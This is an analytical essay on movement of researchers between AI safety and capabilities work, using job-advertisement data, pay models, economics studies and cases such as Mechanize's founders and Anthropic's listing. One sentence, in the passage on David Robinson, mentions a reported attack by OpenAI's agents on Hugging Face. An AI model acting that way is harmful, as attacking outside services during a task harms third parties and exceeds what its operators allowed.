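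Carlsmith wasn't sure that he had made the right choice. He took seriously the argument that the greatest danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, rather than from models that follow badly written ones. Writing "do not take over the world" in a constitution is easy, but building a model that obeys it is hard. If this argument is correct, a researcher who worries about AI takeover should spend less time on the constitution and more on making models follow it. Carlsmith still thought the job was worth trying, and said that he might move to other work at Anthropic if it didn't suit him.

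He was a senior researcher who left an independent organisation for a lab, but he stayed in safety work, at least if writing Claude's constitution counts. Even if it doesn't, he was a philosopher who had long studied the dangers of AI, so he is an unlikely example of someone who moved into capabilities work for the high pay.

Open Philanthropy, which lost Carlsmith to a lab, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In 2026 it gave a large grant to Resolution, and it is now paying for much of the expansion of alignment research outside the labs. If the grant brings in several researchers as experienced as Carlsmith from outside safety work, it will more than make up for his departure. But if it mostly brings in people from the UK institute and smaller nonprofits, those organisations will be left with vacancies.

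### From Epoch AI to Mechanize and Google

The founders of the start-up Mechanize made the clearest change of direction. Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had also worked there. Fortune describes Epoch as a nonprofit industry watchdog, which studies what drives progress in AI and forecasts its effects on the economy and society. In April 2025 the three announced Mechanize, which had a very different purpose.

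In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed building simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn to do people's jobs through reinforcement learning. They wanted to automate the whole economy "as soon as possible", and they put the market at about $60 trillion a year, their estimate of the world's total wages. Supplying training data and tests that make models better at these jobs is capabilities work. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, was one of the investors.

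Some people in AI safety were furious. Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, called Besiroglu "a traitor". But whether the founders left safety work depends on how one classifies their earlier work at Epoch, which measures trends in computing power, data and model performance. Safety researchers, labs and investors all use its findings. If its research doesn't count as safety work, capabilities work gained three people without drawing any from safety work, though safety researchers did lose some people whose research they had found useful.

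The three left Epoch to start a company because they saw an opening for one, not because a lab hired them away, though the labs' demand for training data had presumably made the opening attractive. But a lab eventually acquired their skills. In August, Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026) relayed a report that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for Mechanize, which had about 35 staff. Google wanted to improve its models' coding. The hiring deal was complete by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which cited Business Insider. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been at Google DeepMind since August.

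Besiroglu was working at a frontier lab about 16 months after announcing Mechanize. A count of people who leave nonprofits directly for labs would miss him, because he spent that time at a start-up. Listing him in 2025 as someone who had left a nonprofit without joining a lab would have been just as misleading.

Carlsmith's departure and the three from Epoch are about as many as the known moves from labs to nonprofits, and they leave out less prominent people. Labs have probably hired some staff from organisations such as Apollo Research and the UK institute, because these train people to test for dangerous capabilities and labs need experienced testers. Without staff records from both sides, a reader can't tell whether more people move from the labs to independent bodies or the other way.

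### Openings for people who leave a lab

Job advertisements roughly indicate how many capabilities researchers the independent organisations could hire. Weronika (2026) analysed 3,654 advertisements for AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board tags each advertisement with the main skills the job requires. In this analysis, "labs" means Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

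| Employer | Advertisements | Tagged "research" | Tagged both "research" and "software engineering" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 645 | 239 | 111 |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 205 | 43 |
| Public institutions | 386 | 186 | 60 |

Nonprofits and public institutions together advertised 391 research jobs, compared with the labs' 239. But many of the nonprofit and public jobs would suit a policy researcher better than someone from a pretraining team. For people who combine research with software engineering, as most capabilities researchers do, nonprofits and public institutions advertised 103 jobs and the labs advertised 111.

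The UK institute placed 45 of those 103 advertisements. An engineer who wants to leave a lab for independent work therefore depends heavily on one government employer. Elsewhere in the public sector, only 20 of 171 advertisements were tagged as software engineering. If the UK government cut the institute's budget, much of this route would close.

Advertisements are an imperfect measure of jobs. Employers may advertise the same job twice or hire several people from one advertisement, and they fill some jobs without advertising. The board also lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers likely to do a lot of good, so ordinary pretraining jobs are missing from the labs' total. The comparison is between safety and security jobs in different places, and can't show how many openings a capabilities researcher would have to pass up to take one of these jobs.

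Independent organisations appear to offer many senior posts, so an experienced researcher would not necessarily have to take a step down to join one. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 openings that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June and found that 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. Eleven advertisements stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median was four years.

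Not all senior roles are research roles, though, and the snapshot's examples include chief of staff and director. Of the 349 leadership jobs in Weronika's data, only 8.6% required research skills, and 2.9%, or about ten jobs in three years, required software engineering. Weronika warns against reading much into this, since a leader may need technical knowledge that the tags don't record, and senior jobs are especially likely to go unadvertised. Still, a pretraining lead who wants to run a technical team may find that many senior openings are for managers and policy specialists.

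References may be a bigger obstacle for someone changing role. The hiring managers who spoke to MATS Research said they relied above all on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague, because they had too little time for supervision to risk a bad hire. A glowing reference from a pretraining manager unknown in safety research would carry less weight. Someone who has worked alongside a lab's alignment team could get a more useful one, which may partly explain why people who move to nonprofits tend to have done safety work already.

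Some interviewees thought trial periods of about four weeks would let them assess more candidates. That would help people without the right contacts, but an engineer with a full-time job at a lab might find it hard to take four weeks off. Internal rules on staff numbers stopped some larger organisations from growing even though they had room for more people.

### Pay, computing power and access to models

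Money used to be an obvious constraint on nonprofits, and probably still is for some, but Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows how quickly that can change. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation with the funder. Resolution gets a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The hiring condition suggests that the funder saw a shortage of people as a real possibility.

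Resolution's founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting from the same small group as other safety organisations. They don't plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring. This makes sense for an organisation in a hurry, but Resolution will then add to safety work mainly if it attracts experienced people from outside the field, such as mathematicians or capabilities researchers. Otherwise it will take staff from other safety organisations.

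Resolution promises pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, but it won't match the value of shares in a frontier lab. Google reportedly discussed paying more than nine times Resolution's entire grant for Mechanize and its roughly 35 staff. That money would have covered more than salaries, but it indicates how much labs can spend on a small group of people. Labs may also end up indirectly funding some independent research, since Resolution expects a large increase in donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public.

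Resolution will pay for AI systems to help with mathematics and for small and medium-sized experiments, but it has ruled out large training runs. A theorist can work well under those conditions, but an engineer whose main skill is keeping a training run going across thousands of chips would have to learn a different job, and might reasonably feel that years of expertise were going to waste. This is another reason to expect more people to join from alignment teams than from pretraining teams.

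Access to models may become a bigger obstacle than money. Labs now withhold some of their most capable models from general release for significant periods. Resolution expects that a lab will share such a model only with organisations that have invested heavily in security, and that it may sometimes be unable to share one at all, because others have a say in who gets access. Strong security is expensive, and a group of five or ten researchers can't spread the cost over many projects as a large nonprofit can. A person who leaves a lab for a small nonprofit may therefore study older models than their former colleagues do.

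Resolution's founders accept that joining a lab would have solved several of these problems, including access to models and to information about how labs train them, and that some research is better done there. Independent organisations can probably most easily attract technical staff who least need a lab's resources, such as theorists and people who test released models.

### Inside knowledge and freedom to speak

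Researchers who leave a lab take with them knowledge that independent organisations find hard to get otherwise. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years, helped draft its framework for dealing with severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. After he resigned, he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without taking enough care. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was already public, but Robinson could add that such incidents were "typical of the industry" given how fast people work.

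Financial Express reports that Robinson objected to releasing systems first and strengthening their safeguards when problems appear. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This is one person's view, but Robinson had seen 12 launches from the inside, which few of the company's critics have.

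A pretraining engineer would bring different knowledge, such as which shortcuts a team takes in a training run and which warning signs it tends to ignore. Independent researchers may need this even more, since their recruits usually come from safety or policy. But much of what the engineer knows will be confidential, and methods change so fast that some of it will soon be out of date.

Leaving a lab also makes it easier to speak freely. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, he cited constraints on publishing as one of his reasons and wrote that neither OpenAI "nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. A policy researcher who had worked closely with him left soon afterwards because she believed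 she could do more for safe AI outside OpenAI.

Resolution gives the same consideration as a reason to stay independent. Its research may succeed, or it may find evidence that alignment is much harder than people hope. In the second case, the founders wrote, "We might need to yell", and that is easier from outside a lab. Irving has already warned the public, writing in Time in October 2026 that there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of AI systems smarter than people.

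But lab employees also speak publicly. Evan Hubinger gave his own alarming estimate in public while leading alignment science at Anthropic. Carlsmith needs the company's approval only for what he writes about his work there, and can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. He admitted that social pressure and confidential information might still hold him back, and said that no longer being able to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

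How much freedom a person gains by leaving depends on the lab and on what they want to say. Robinson could hardly have published an article about OpenAI's broken culture while he still oversaw its safety reports. A researcher who mainly wants to publish technical results on alignment may gain little by leaving, and will lose the chance to raise objections before a launch.

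## Whether pay or mission decides where researchers go

Someone who leaves a frontier lab for a nonprofit usually gives up shares whose value the nonprofit can't match. Such moves don't rule out a talent drain driven by pay and computing power, because some researchers can put purpose first while many of their colleagues still choose work based on pay.

### The pay gap at which a choice flips

In economics, a compensating differential is a difference in pay that makes up for some other difference between two jobs. Night work often pays more than day work because most people dislike working at night. Similarly, a worker may accept lower pay for a job they value for other reasons.

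Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has two offers. A pretraining team offers $700,000 a year and an alignment team offers $450,000. She would give up as much as $200,000 a year to work on alignment, but no more. The gap is $250,000, so she joins the pretraining team. Her choice flips at a gap of $200,000, which means that the alignment team could recruit her by offering a little over $500,000. In general, she takes the safety job if

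value to her of the safety job's other advantages > capabilities pay − safety pay

Jobs differ in more than pay and purpose. If the pretraining team also gave her extra computing power that she valued at $50,000 a year, the safety job's net advantage would shrink, and her choice would change at a pay gap of $150,000.

Researchers differ in how much pay they would give up to do safety work, so a few famous moves can mislead. For example, five researchers might be willing to give up at most $0, $50,000, $150,000, $200,000 and $600,000 a year. If the pay gap is $100,000, three of them choose safety. At $175,000 two do, and at $250,000 only one does. That last researcher can truthfully say that money didn't decide it for her, but two others who would have chosen safety at $100,000 no longer do because the gap is wider.

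The top of Anthropic's advertised salary range was $85,000 higher for pretraining than for alignment in January 2026, and $350,000 higher in July. The bottom of the range was the same for both in July. If the gap in actual offers grew by a similar amount, people who needed between $85,000 and $350,000 more to choose pretraining over alignment would have had a new reason to choose it.

Equal percentage raises widen the dollar gap between two offers. If both offers in the first example rose by half, the gap would grow from $250,000 to $375,000. A lab could therefore draw people towards capabilities work without favouring it in percentage terms. But people who already have plenty of money may be more willing to give some up.

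### What scientists give up to do science

How much pay people sacrifice is hard to measure because able researchers get better offers of every kind. In an invented example, the abler of two biologists can earn $100,000 in a job that lets her publish or $120,000 in one that doesn't. The other can earn $70,000 or $85,000 in the same two kinds of job. If the abler one takes the job with publishing and the other takes the job without it, the one who publishes earns $15,000 more. Freedom to publish then appears to come with higher pay, even though either biologist would have to accept less pay to get it.

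In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers and compared the offers made to each person. Jobs that allowed more involvement in science came with lower wages. The result held when he excluded academic jobs, so it didn't just reflect low pay at universities. It depended critically on comparing each researcher's offers with one another.

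Stern's result makes it plausible that AI researchers would also accept less money for work they value. But the biologists he studied gave up pay to do science, which they may have enjoyed or needed for their careers, and not necessarily to help anyone. An alignment researcher may likewise choose the field because its problems are interesting, and a pretraining researcher may find pretraining just as interesting.

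No one appears to have published a comparison of capabilities and safety job offers made to the same AI researchers. Training programmes such as MATS could attempt one by asking former participants about every offer they received, including those they turned down. Advertised salaries are a poor substitute because capabilities and safety jobs may attract people of different ability and experience.

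An average would also hide large differences between people. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about how much extra pay they would want in an industry job that restricted publishing. Their answers varied considerably, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly for getting jobs wanted less than those who valued it for advancing knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists tended to want more.

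If safety work resembles publishing in this respect, the most capable people who care about it may be the hardest to hire away. A drain would then do less damage than the number of departures suggests. But this is a guess based on another field, and some very capable AI researchers may care little about safety.

### Matching workers to missions

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) explains how employers with a mission can recruit people without matching commercial pay. In their model, some workers care only about money, while others also care about a particular mission. When employers compete for staff, the workers who care about a mission end up with employers who share it.

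In the model, a worker's effort is also the probability that a project succeeds. The employer can't check effort directly, so it pays a bonus for success. Effort costs the worker half its square, and the worker's best choice is

effort = bonus + motivation

Here "motivation" means the value the worker gets from success apart from pay. Suppose success is worth 0.5 to the employer, there is no fixed wage, and the worker has no good alternative. The employer's best bonus is half the difference between 0.5 and the worker's motivation. A worker with motivation of 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.2 and supplies effort of 0.3. One with motivation of 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.1 and supplies effort of 0.4, so the more motivated worker works harder for half the bonus.

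Competition from commercial employers changes this. The second worker's job is worth 0.08 to her, net of her effort. If a commercial firm offers her a job worth 0.125, her employer has to double her bonus to 0.2 to keep her. Besley and Ghatak call this the outside option effect. They use it to interpret evidence from American hospitals, where nonprofits tied top managers' pay more closely to economic performance as market competition increased.

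The model therefore supports part of each side's argument. A lab or nonprofit with a convincing safety mission can hire people for less than they could earn elsewhere, which the offset reading requires. But when commercial pay rises far enough, even an employer whose mission its staff share has to pay more or lose them. The model assumes that mission-driven employers can afford the increase, but a safety nonprofit that depends on donors may not be able to.

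Employers can also lose motivated workers by changing the mission. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI fits this idea, since he objected to the company's priorities and a larger bonus would not have addressed his objection. Besley and Ghatak suggest that a board of trustees can help protect against such changes, and Anthropic's trust, which can dismiss directors, can be understood this way.

Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can tell perfectly which workers are motivated by the mission, which fits AI labs badly. A lab has to guess, and a candidate who mainly wants the money has good reason to talk about safety.

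### AI researchers who leave universities

The best large study of pay and movement among AI researchers concerns universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. It linked publication records to confidential Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings, so it could follow people who stopped publishing after leaving a university.

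In 2021, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities. After adjusting for inflation, this gap of roughly $1.5 million was about five times as large as in 2001. The true gap may be larger, because the earnings data leave out unexercised share options and gains on shares that researchers already owned.

The share of university researchers who moved to industry each year also rose, from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Around 70% of those who moved were still in industry within five years of leaving.

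These trends fit the idea that higher pay draws people away, but other things changed too. After 2017, young researchers moved more often to large, long-established firms, while their moves to other firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published that year and that works especially well with a lot of data and computing power. Large firms had both, so a researcher might have joined one for the hardware as much as for the salary. This hardly affects the drain claim, which includes resources as well as pay, but it matters to anyone who hopes to stop a drain by raising salaries alone.

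The study also compares people who moved to industry with similar people who moved between universities. This is fairer than comparing movers with those who stayed, because both groups were willing to change jobs. Those who went to industry gained 63% in earnings relative to those who changed universities. For scientists in all fields, the gain was 23%.

They also published about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained many more patents. Some of the 63% could therefore be compensation for giving up publishing. The study can't show how much, because it records the jobs people accepted but not the offers they declined. Stern was able to address that question, though with much narrower data.

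The study does not compare capabilities work with safety work. It counts every job outside higher education as industry, so it would put a professor who joined an alignment team at Anthropic in the same category as one who joined a pretraining team at Google. Even someone who left a university for a safety nonprofit would count as having moved to industry. The study makes it more plausible that money and computing power influence where AI researchers work, but it doesn't show whether safety work lost anyone as a result.

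### Meta's offers

In July 2025, Meta began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. Some included large cash bonuses and payment for the unvested shares that recruits would lose by leaving their old employer. Losing those shares normally makes it expensive to leave.

Meta hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. Both appear to have been in capabilities work already, so hiring them took no one out of safety. Any effect on safety work was less direct. Rivals had to spend more to keep capabilities staff, and OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. These bonuses widen the pay gap between capabilities and safety researchers unless safety researchers get similar ones.

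Anthropic refused to match Meta's pay offers. According to Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*, Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message that the company would not compromise its pay principles when individuals received outside offers. Jackson (2025) reported in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* that Amodei thought it unfair for an employee to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick their name.

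Amodei said that Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, even though it had tried to hire more. He told a podcast that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", according to Fortune (2025). In his view, Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, which money couldn't buy. At least two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, reportedly went to Meta anyway.

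If Amodei's account is right, some people at Anthropic turned down very large sums, but he had an interest in persuading everyone else to stay. Sam Altman similarly claimed that none of his best people at OpenAI had accepted Meta's offers, and OpenAI couldn't rely on Anthropic's reputation for safety to keep them. Outsiders would need to know how many people at each lab received offers, and on what terms, before crediting the difference in retention to Anthropic's mission. SignalFire's retention rates can't help because they cover a period that ended before Meta's hiring spree.

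Refusing a large offer can prove little about what decides where a researcher goes. Andrew Tulloch, who co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, initially turned down a Meta package that reportedly included $1.5 billion in bonuses, but joined Meta a few months later. His case shows that researchers outside safety-branded labs can also refuse enormous offers, and that a refusal may not last.

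### Why Anthropic's shares confuse the question

The people who stayed at Anthropic in 2025 owned, or were earning, shares in a company whose value was rising fast. In August 2025, Fortune described it as worth $61.5 billion, although Entrepreneur reported that it was already in funding talks at $170 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that it was worth $380 billion by February 2026 and that a funding round had valued it at $965 billion by June. The Standard reported that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November and at $1.3 trillion by the end of the first day's trading.

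| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Multiple reached by the first day's close |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $61.5 billion | 21 |
| August 2025, in funding talks | $170 billion | 7.6 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 3.4 |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | 1.3 |

The value of an employee's shares rose by less than these multiples, because the company issued new shares to raise money. Suppose a researcher had $10 million in unvested shares in August 2025, priced at the $61.5 billion valuation, and new share issues later reduced her stake by a quarter. At the end of the first day's trading, her shares would have been worth about $159 million. If Meta had offered her $100 million and paid her only $10 million for the shares she gave up, staying at Anthropic could have made her richer.

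She couldn't have known that in August 2025, and her motive depends on what she expected then. But funding talks were already at nearly three times the earlier valuation, so she had good reason to expect a large gain. A researcher who cared only about money and believed in the company's prospects could have made the same choice as one who cared only about safety. It is just as hard to infer the motive of anyone who received a large grant of shares when moving to Anthropic from another lab, whether to work on pretraining or alignment.

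Anthropic has tried to distinguish recruits who come for the mission from those who come for the pay. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company's interviewers were asking candidates whether they would put the mission above the share price. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews since its first day.

Candidates give up nothing by answering an interview question, however, and they can rehearse their answers. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. The Next Web argued more generally that pay can't distinguish between candidates when every lab offers millions. It also reported that some people wanted to secure their shares before a listing, which gave them a reason to join quickly regardless of their views on safety.

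People can also want money to serve the mission. Dario Amodei has repeatedly pledged to give away 80% of his wealth, and someone who planned to fund alignment research would have good reason to prefer valuable shares. Besley and Ghatak argue that giving money to a cause is usually an imperfect substitute for working on it, partly because people value their own involvement. But an engineer with no talent for alignment research might well do more good by donating to safety work, even though the engineer's job would still advance capabilities.

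### Moves that cost the mover money

A job choice is better evidence of a person's motives when they accept lower pay to make it. If a researcher takes a safety job that pays $300,000 a year less than their best other offer, the safety job's other advantages must be worth at least $300,000 a year to them. If the safety job pays more, the choice doesn't show how much they care about safety.

Whether a researcher gave up pay by moving depends on the best offer they could have accepted, which outsiders rarely know. Daniel Murfet gave up the job security of a tenured university post to work on alignment, but Resolution now promises better pay than universities normally do. Geoffrey Irving probably gave up more money when he went from DeepMind to a government institute, but he already worked in safety, so his choice is weak evidence about what draws people out of capabilities work.

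Jacob Coxon is a better example. He left his pretraining job at Anthropic about ten weeks before the listing, when his shares had not fully vested. That is strong evidence that he wasn't motivated by money, although his OpenAI shares would have made the loss easier to bear. In November he told an audience at Stanford that those shares were "blood money" but that he liked money, and he didn't promise to donate their value until people had ridiculed him online. His resignation also shows only that he would give up money to leave capabilities work. It doesn't show what he would have given up to take a safety job, because he had decided against one at Anthropic.

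A pay cut doesn't show which advantage of the new job persuaded someone to take it. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes research by Michael Roach and a colleague on why able people accept lower pay at start-ups than they could get at companies such as Google. The reason given is love of the job. Someone who took a pay cut to join Anthropic in 2021 might have wanted to prevent a catastrophe or to build something new with a small group of friends, and many probably wanted both.

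Even if every known case of sacrifice were about safety, a few cases would be weak evidence about the typical researcher. Suppose 950 of 1,000 capabilities researchers would give up less than $50,000 a year to do safety work, and the other 50 would give up more than $300,000. If safety jobs pay $200,000 less and have room for everyone who wants one, only those 50 would move. Reporters could write 50 accurate profiles of people who put their principles first, even though 95% of the researchers had stayed where the pay was higher. The answers in *The Price of Silence* vary widely, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

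Refusals and resignations also attract attention because they are unusual. An engineer who thinks about moving to an alignment team, looks at the salary and stays in pretraining doesn't post a statement about it. A fair sample would have to include people like that.

The Anthropic listing may provide some of the missing evidence. Once employees can sell their shares, those who stayed mainly for the money will have less reason to remain, and those who wanted to do safety work elsewhere will be better able to afford it. If many capabilities researchers then left for alignment jobs at nonprofits, safety work would gain people, but the timing would also suggest that pay had kept them in capabilities work until then, as the drain claim assumes.

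## Counting both directions, with replacement and new entrants

Pay and mission help explain why individual researchers move. But the safety workforce shrinks only if more people leave it than join it, and the well-known movers are a small part of the total.

### Adding up who joins and who leaves

Over any period, the number of safety researchers changes like this:

change in safety researchers = new entrants + arrivals from capabilities − departures to capabilities − other exits

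New entrants to safety work come from outside both safety and capabilities work. They include graduates and people from other fields, such as the mathematician Daniel Murfet. Other exits from safety work include retirement and a move into political campaigning. Moves between safety teams, such as Jan Leike's, don't change the total number of people in safety work. The net flow counts only moves between capabilities and safety work, so it leaves out new entrants and other exits.

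Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which 50 people switch in each direction in a year.

| | Safety to capabilities | Capabilities to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the start | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Researchers who switched | 50 | 50 |
| Share who switched | 5% | 0.5% |

The net flow is zero, yet a safety researcher is ten times as likely to switch as a capabilities researcher, so the rate claim is true in this example. If capabilities researchers had also switched at a rate of 5%, 500 of them would have moved into safety work, for a net gain of 450 people.

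Some of the difference in rates may reflect how many jobs each side has to offer, so it doesn't have to mean that capabilities work is more attractive. A field of 1,000 people would struggle to find jobs and supervisors for 500 arrivals in one year, whereas employers with 10,000 capabilities researchers could easily absorb another 50.

At these rates, both groups would stay the same size if nobody else came or went. If safety researchers left at half the rate (2.5% a year), safety work would gain 25 people in the first year and then grow more slowly each year, towards about 1,830 of the 11,000 researchers. A modest change in the rate at which safety staff leave can have a large effect over time.

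Now suppose that 200 new entrants join safety work during the year and 80 people leave it for other reasons. The total grows by 200 + 50 − 50 − 80 = 120 people, or 12%. A 25% rise in the number of entrants would add 50 people, the same as stopping every departure to capabilities.

### What one move changes after posts are refilled

The sum gives the number of people doing safety work, but not how much any one move changed that number. Employers usually look for a replacement when a researcher leaves, and have usually turned someone else down when they hire one.

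Suppose a pretraining engineer joins an alignment team, and she would do one unit of work a year in either job. Her old lab replaces her with someone who gets 90% as much done, so capabilities work loses only 0.1 units a year. The alignment team had a second-choice candidate who would have done 80% as much as she does. The gain to safety work depends on what happens to that candidate.

| Without the engineer, the alignment job would have | The second-choice candidate now | Gain to safety work |
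|---|---|---|
| Stayed empty | Doesn't exist | 1 unit |
| Gone to the second-choice candidate | Fills a safety job that would have stayed empty, and does as much there | 1 unit |
| Gone to the second-choice candidate | Leaves safety work | 0.2 units |

In general, if the other candidate leaves safety work,

gain to safety = mover's work − other candidate's work

loss to capabilities = mover's work − replacement's work

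The same reasoning applies when someone leaves safety for capabilities. Suppose each replacement does 60% as much as the person who left. Safety work then loses 0.4 units per departure, or 20 units for 50 departures. If each of 50 arrivals displaced a candidate who would have done 80% as much and who then left the field, the arrivals add only 10 units. Safety work is 10 units worse off, even though the net flow is zero. But if all 50 arrivals took jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, they add 50 units, and safety work is 30 units better off.

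These adjustments are for judging what a move caused. A simple headcount shouldn't add replacements separately, because those from outside safety work are already counted as new entrants or arrivals from capabilities work.

Seniority probably makes the biggest difference to these fractions. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS training programme, according to MATS (2026). Many applicants wouldn't have been good enough, but with so many to choose from, a safety team can probably replace a junior researcher without much loss. The shortage of supervisors that hiring managers described to MATS makes senior researchers much harder to replace.

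The top safety job at OpenAI shows how replacement can hide a loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng headed safety systems until she left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI gave the job to Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst. When he announced his departure in July 2026, Saachi Jain, who had been leading safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head.

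OpenAI filled the post both times, so someone who counted only heads of safety would see no loss. But each promotion presumably left other work for someone to take over. Each time another safety employee takes over that work, they leave a gap of their own, until the company either hires somebody from outside safety work or leaves a job empty. OpenAI also lost whatever Weng and Heidecke knew that their successors didn't.

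Companies benefit from the knowledge that new staff bring. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) tracked the moves of AI workers among more than 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested heavily in AI, and the benefit was two to three times as large as for older kinds of information technology. Hiring from these firms brought little benefit unless they had few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments.

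The study measured commercial productivity, which may be a poor guide to safety research, but it suggests that one team's gain from a move doesn't have to equal the other team's loss. A pretraining engineer who joins an alignment team brings knowledge of how training runs work, and her former colleagues still know what she taught them. The same is true when a safety researcher joins a capabilities team, and some of what that person knows may make the team more careful.

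### Zero net flow and the shortfall claim

Testing the shortfall claim requires comparing the whole sum with what it would have been without competitive hiring. The two examples below, again with invented numbers, show how the comparison could turn out.

| | Actual year | No competition, version A | No competition, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entrants | 200 | 300 | 120 |
| Arrivals from capabilities | 50 | 20 | 20 |
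| Departures to capabilities | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Other exits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Change in safety researchers | +120 | +220 | +40 |

The net flow is zero in every column. In version A, competition left safety work with 100 fewer people than it would otherwise have had, because graduates who would have chosen alignment took pretraining jobs. In version B, competition added 80 people, because high pay and publicity drew more people into AI and some chose safety. Zero net flow is equally compatible with both versions, so it neither supports nor refutes the shortfall claim.

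The number of jobs may also limit how many people enter safety work. If safety employers have the money and supervisors for only 200 recruits a year and get thousands of applicants, losing some applicants to pretraining jobs won't reduce the number they hire. But if those are the best applicants, safety teams could get less done with the same number of people, and a head count wouldn't show this.

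Some people who complain of a shortfall mean that there is too little safety work for the number of models labs release. PYMNTS reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster, had greatly shortened its release cycles, and faced rising demands on safety. A safety team that grows by a tenth while the number of launches doubles has less time for each launch. That is a good reason to worry, but competition for researchers isn't necessarily the cause, since faster releases would create the same problem at a lab that never lost anyone.

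### Where newcomers go

New entrants may well outnumber people who switch, so the training programmes that bring many of them into the field are a good place to look for evidence. Most are fellowships, which pay people to work with an experienced mentor for a few months.

In 2025, one analyst reviewed the profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine such fellowships, including MATS and programmes in AI governance. About 80% appeared to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. About 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs but not on an explicit safety team.

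The analyst warned that these were quick estimates. They relied on AI tools to extract the data and on personal judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work. The profiles also covered only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all participants. Someone who went into pretraining might well leave an AI safety fellowship off their profile. If the 647 profiles were 40% of all participants, and 15% of the missing 970 or so worked at labs outside safety teams, the true share of participants in such jobs would be about 11%.

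The 30 people at labs aren't necessarily capabilities researchers either. Some could be working on policy or security. Someone who went straight from a fellowship into pretraining counts as a departure from safety work only if the fellowship counts as a safety job. Such a person is better described as an entrant who didn't stay in safety work.

The records also show that more than a fifth of the 647 had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the alumni of every programme would count many people more than once.

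MATS reported that it had trained 446 fellows over four years, that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. In a 2024 analysis, only 1.4% of alumni who answered a survey had capabilities jobs. Later career data from the programme suggested that eight alumni worked in safety for each one in capabilities.

If the 80% and the eight-to-one ratio are both right, about 10% of alumni, or roughly 45 of the 446, work on capabilities, which is far above 1.4%. More alumni may have moved to capabilities over time, or people in those jobs may have been less likely to answer the survey. The definitions may also differ.

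MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 can't show how many alumni went into capabilities work, partly because its column for frontier labs doesn't separate alignment from pretraining. MATS received 123 responses, with as few as four from some cohorts, and warned that successful alumni and those still in touch with the programme were more likely to answer. In its table, at least 83% of respondents in every cohort worked at an AI safety organisation and at least half worked at a frontier lab, so many people must be counted in both columns. But the accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organisations, of 50% to more than 80%.

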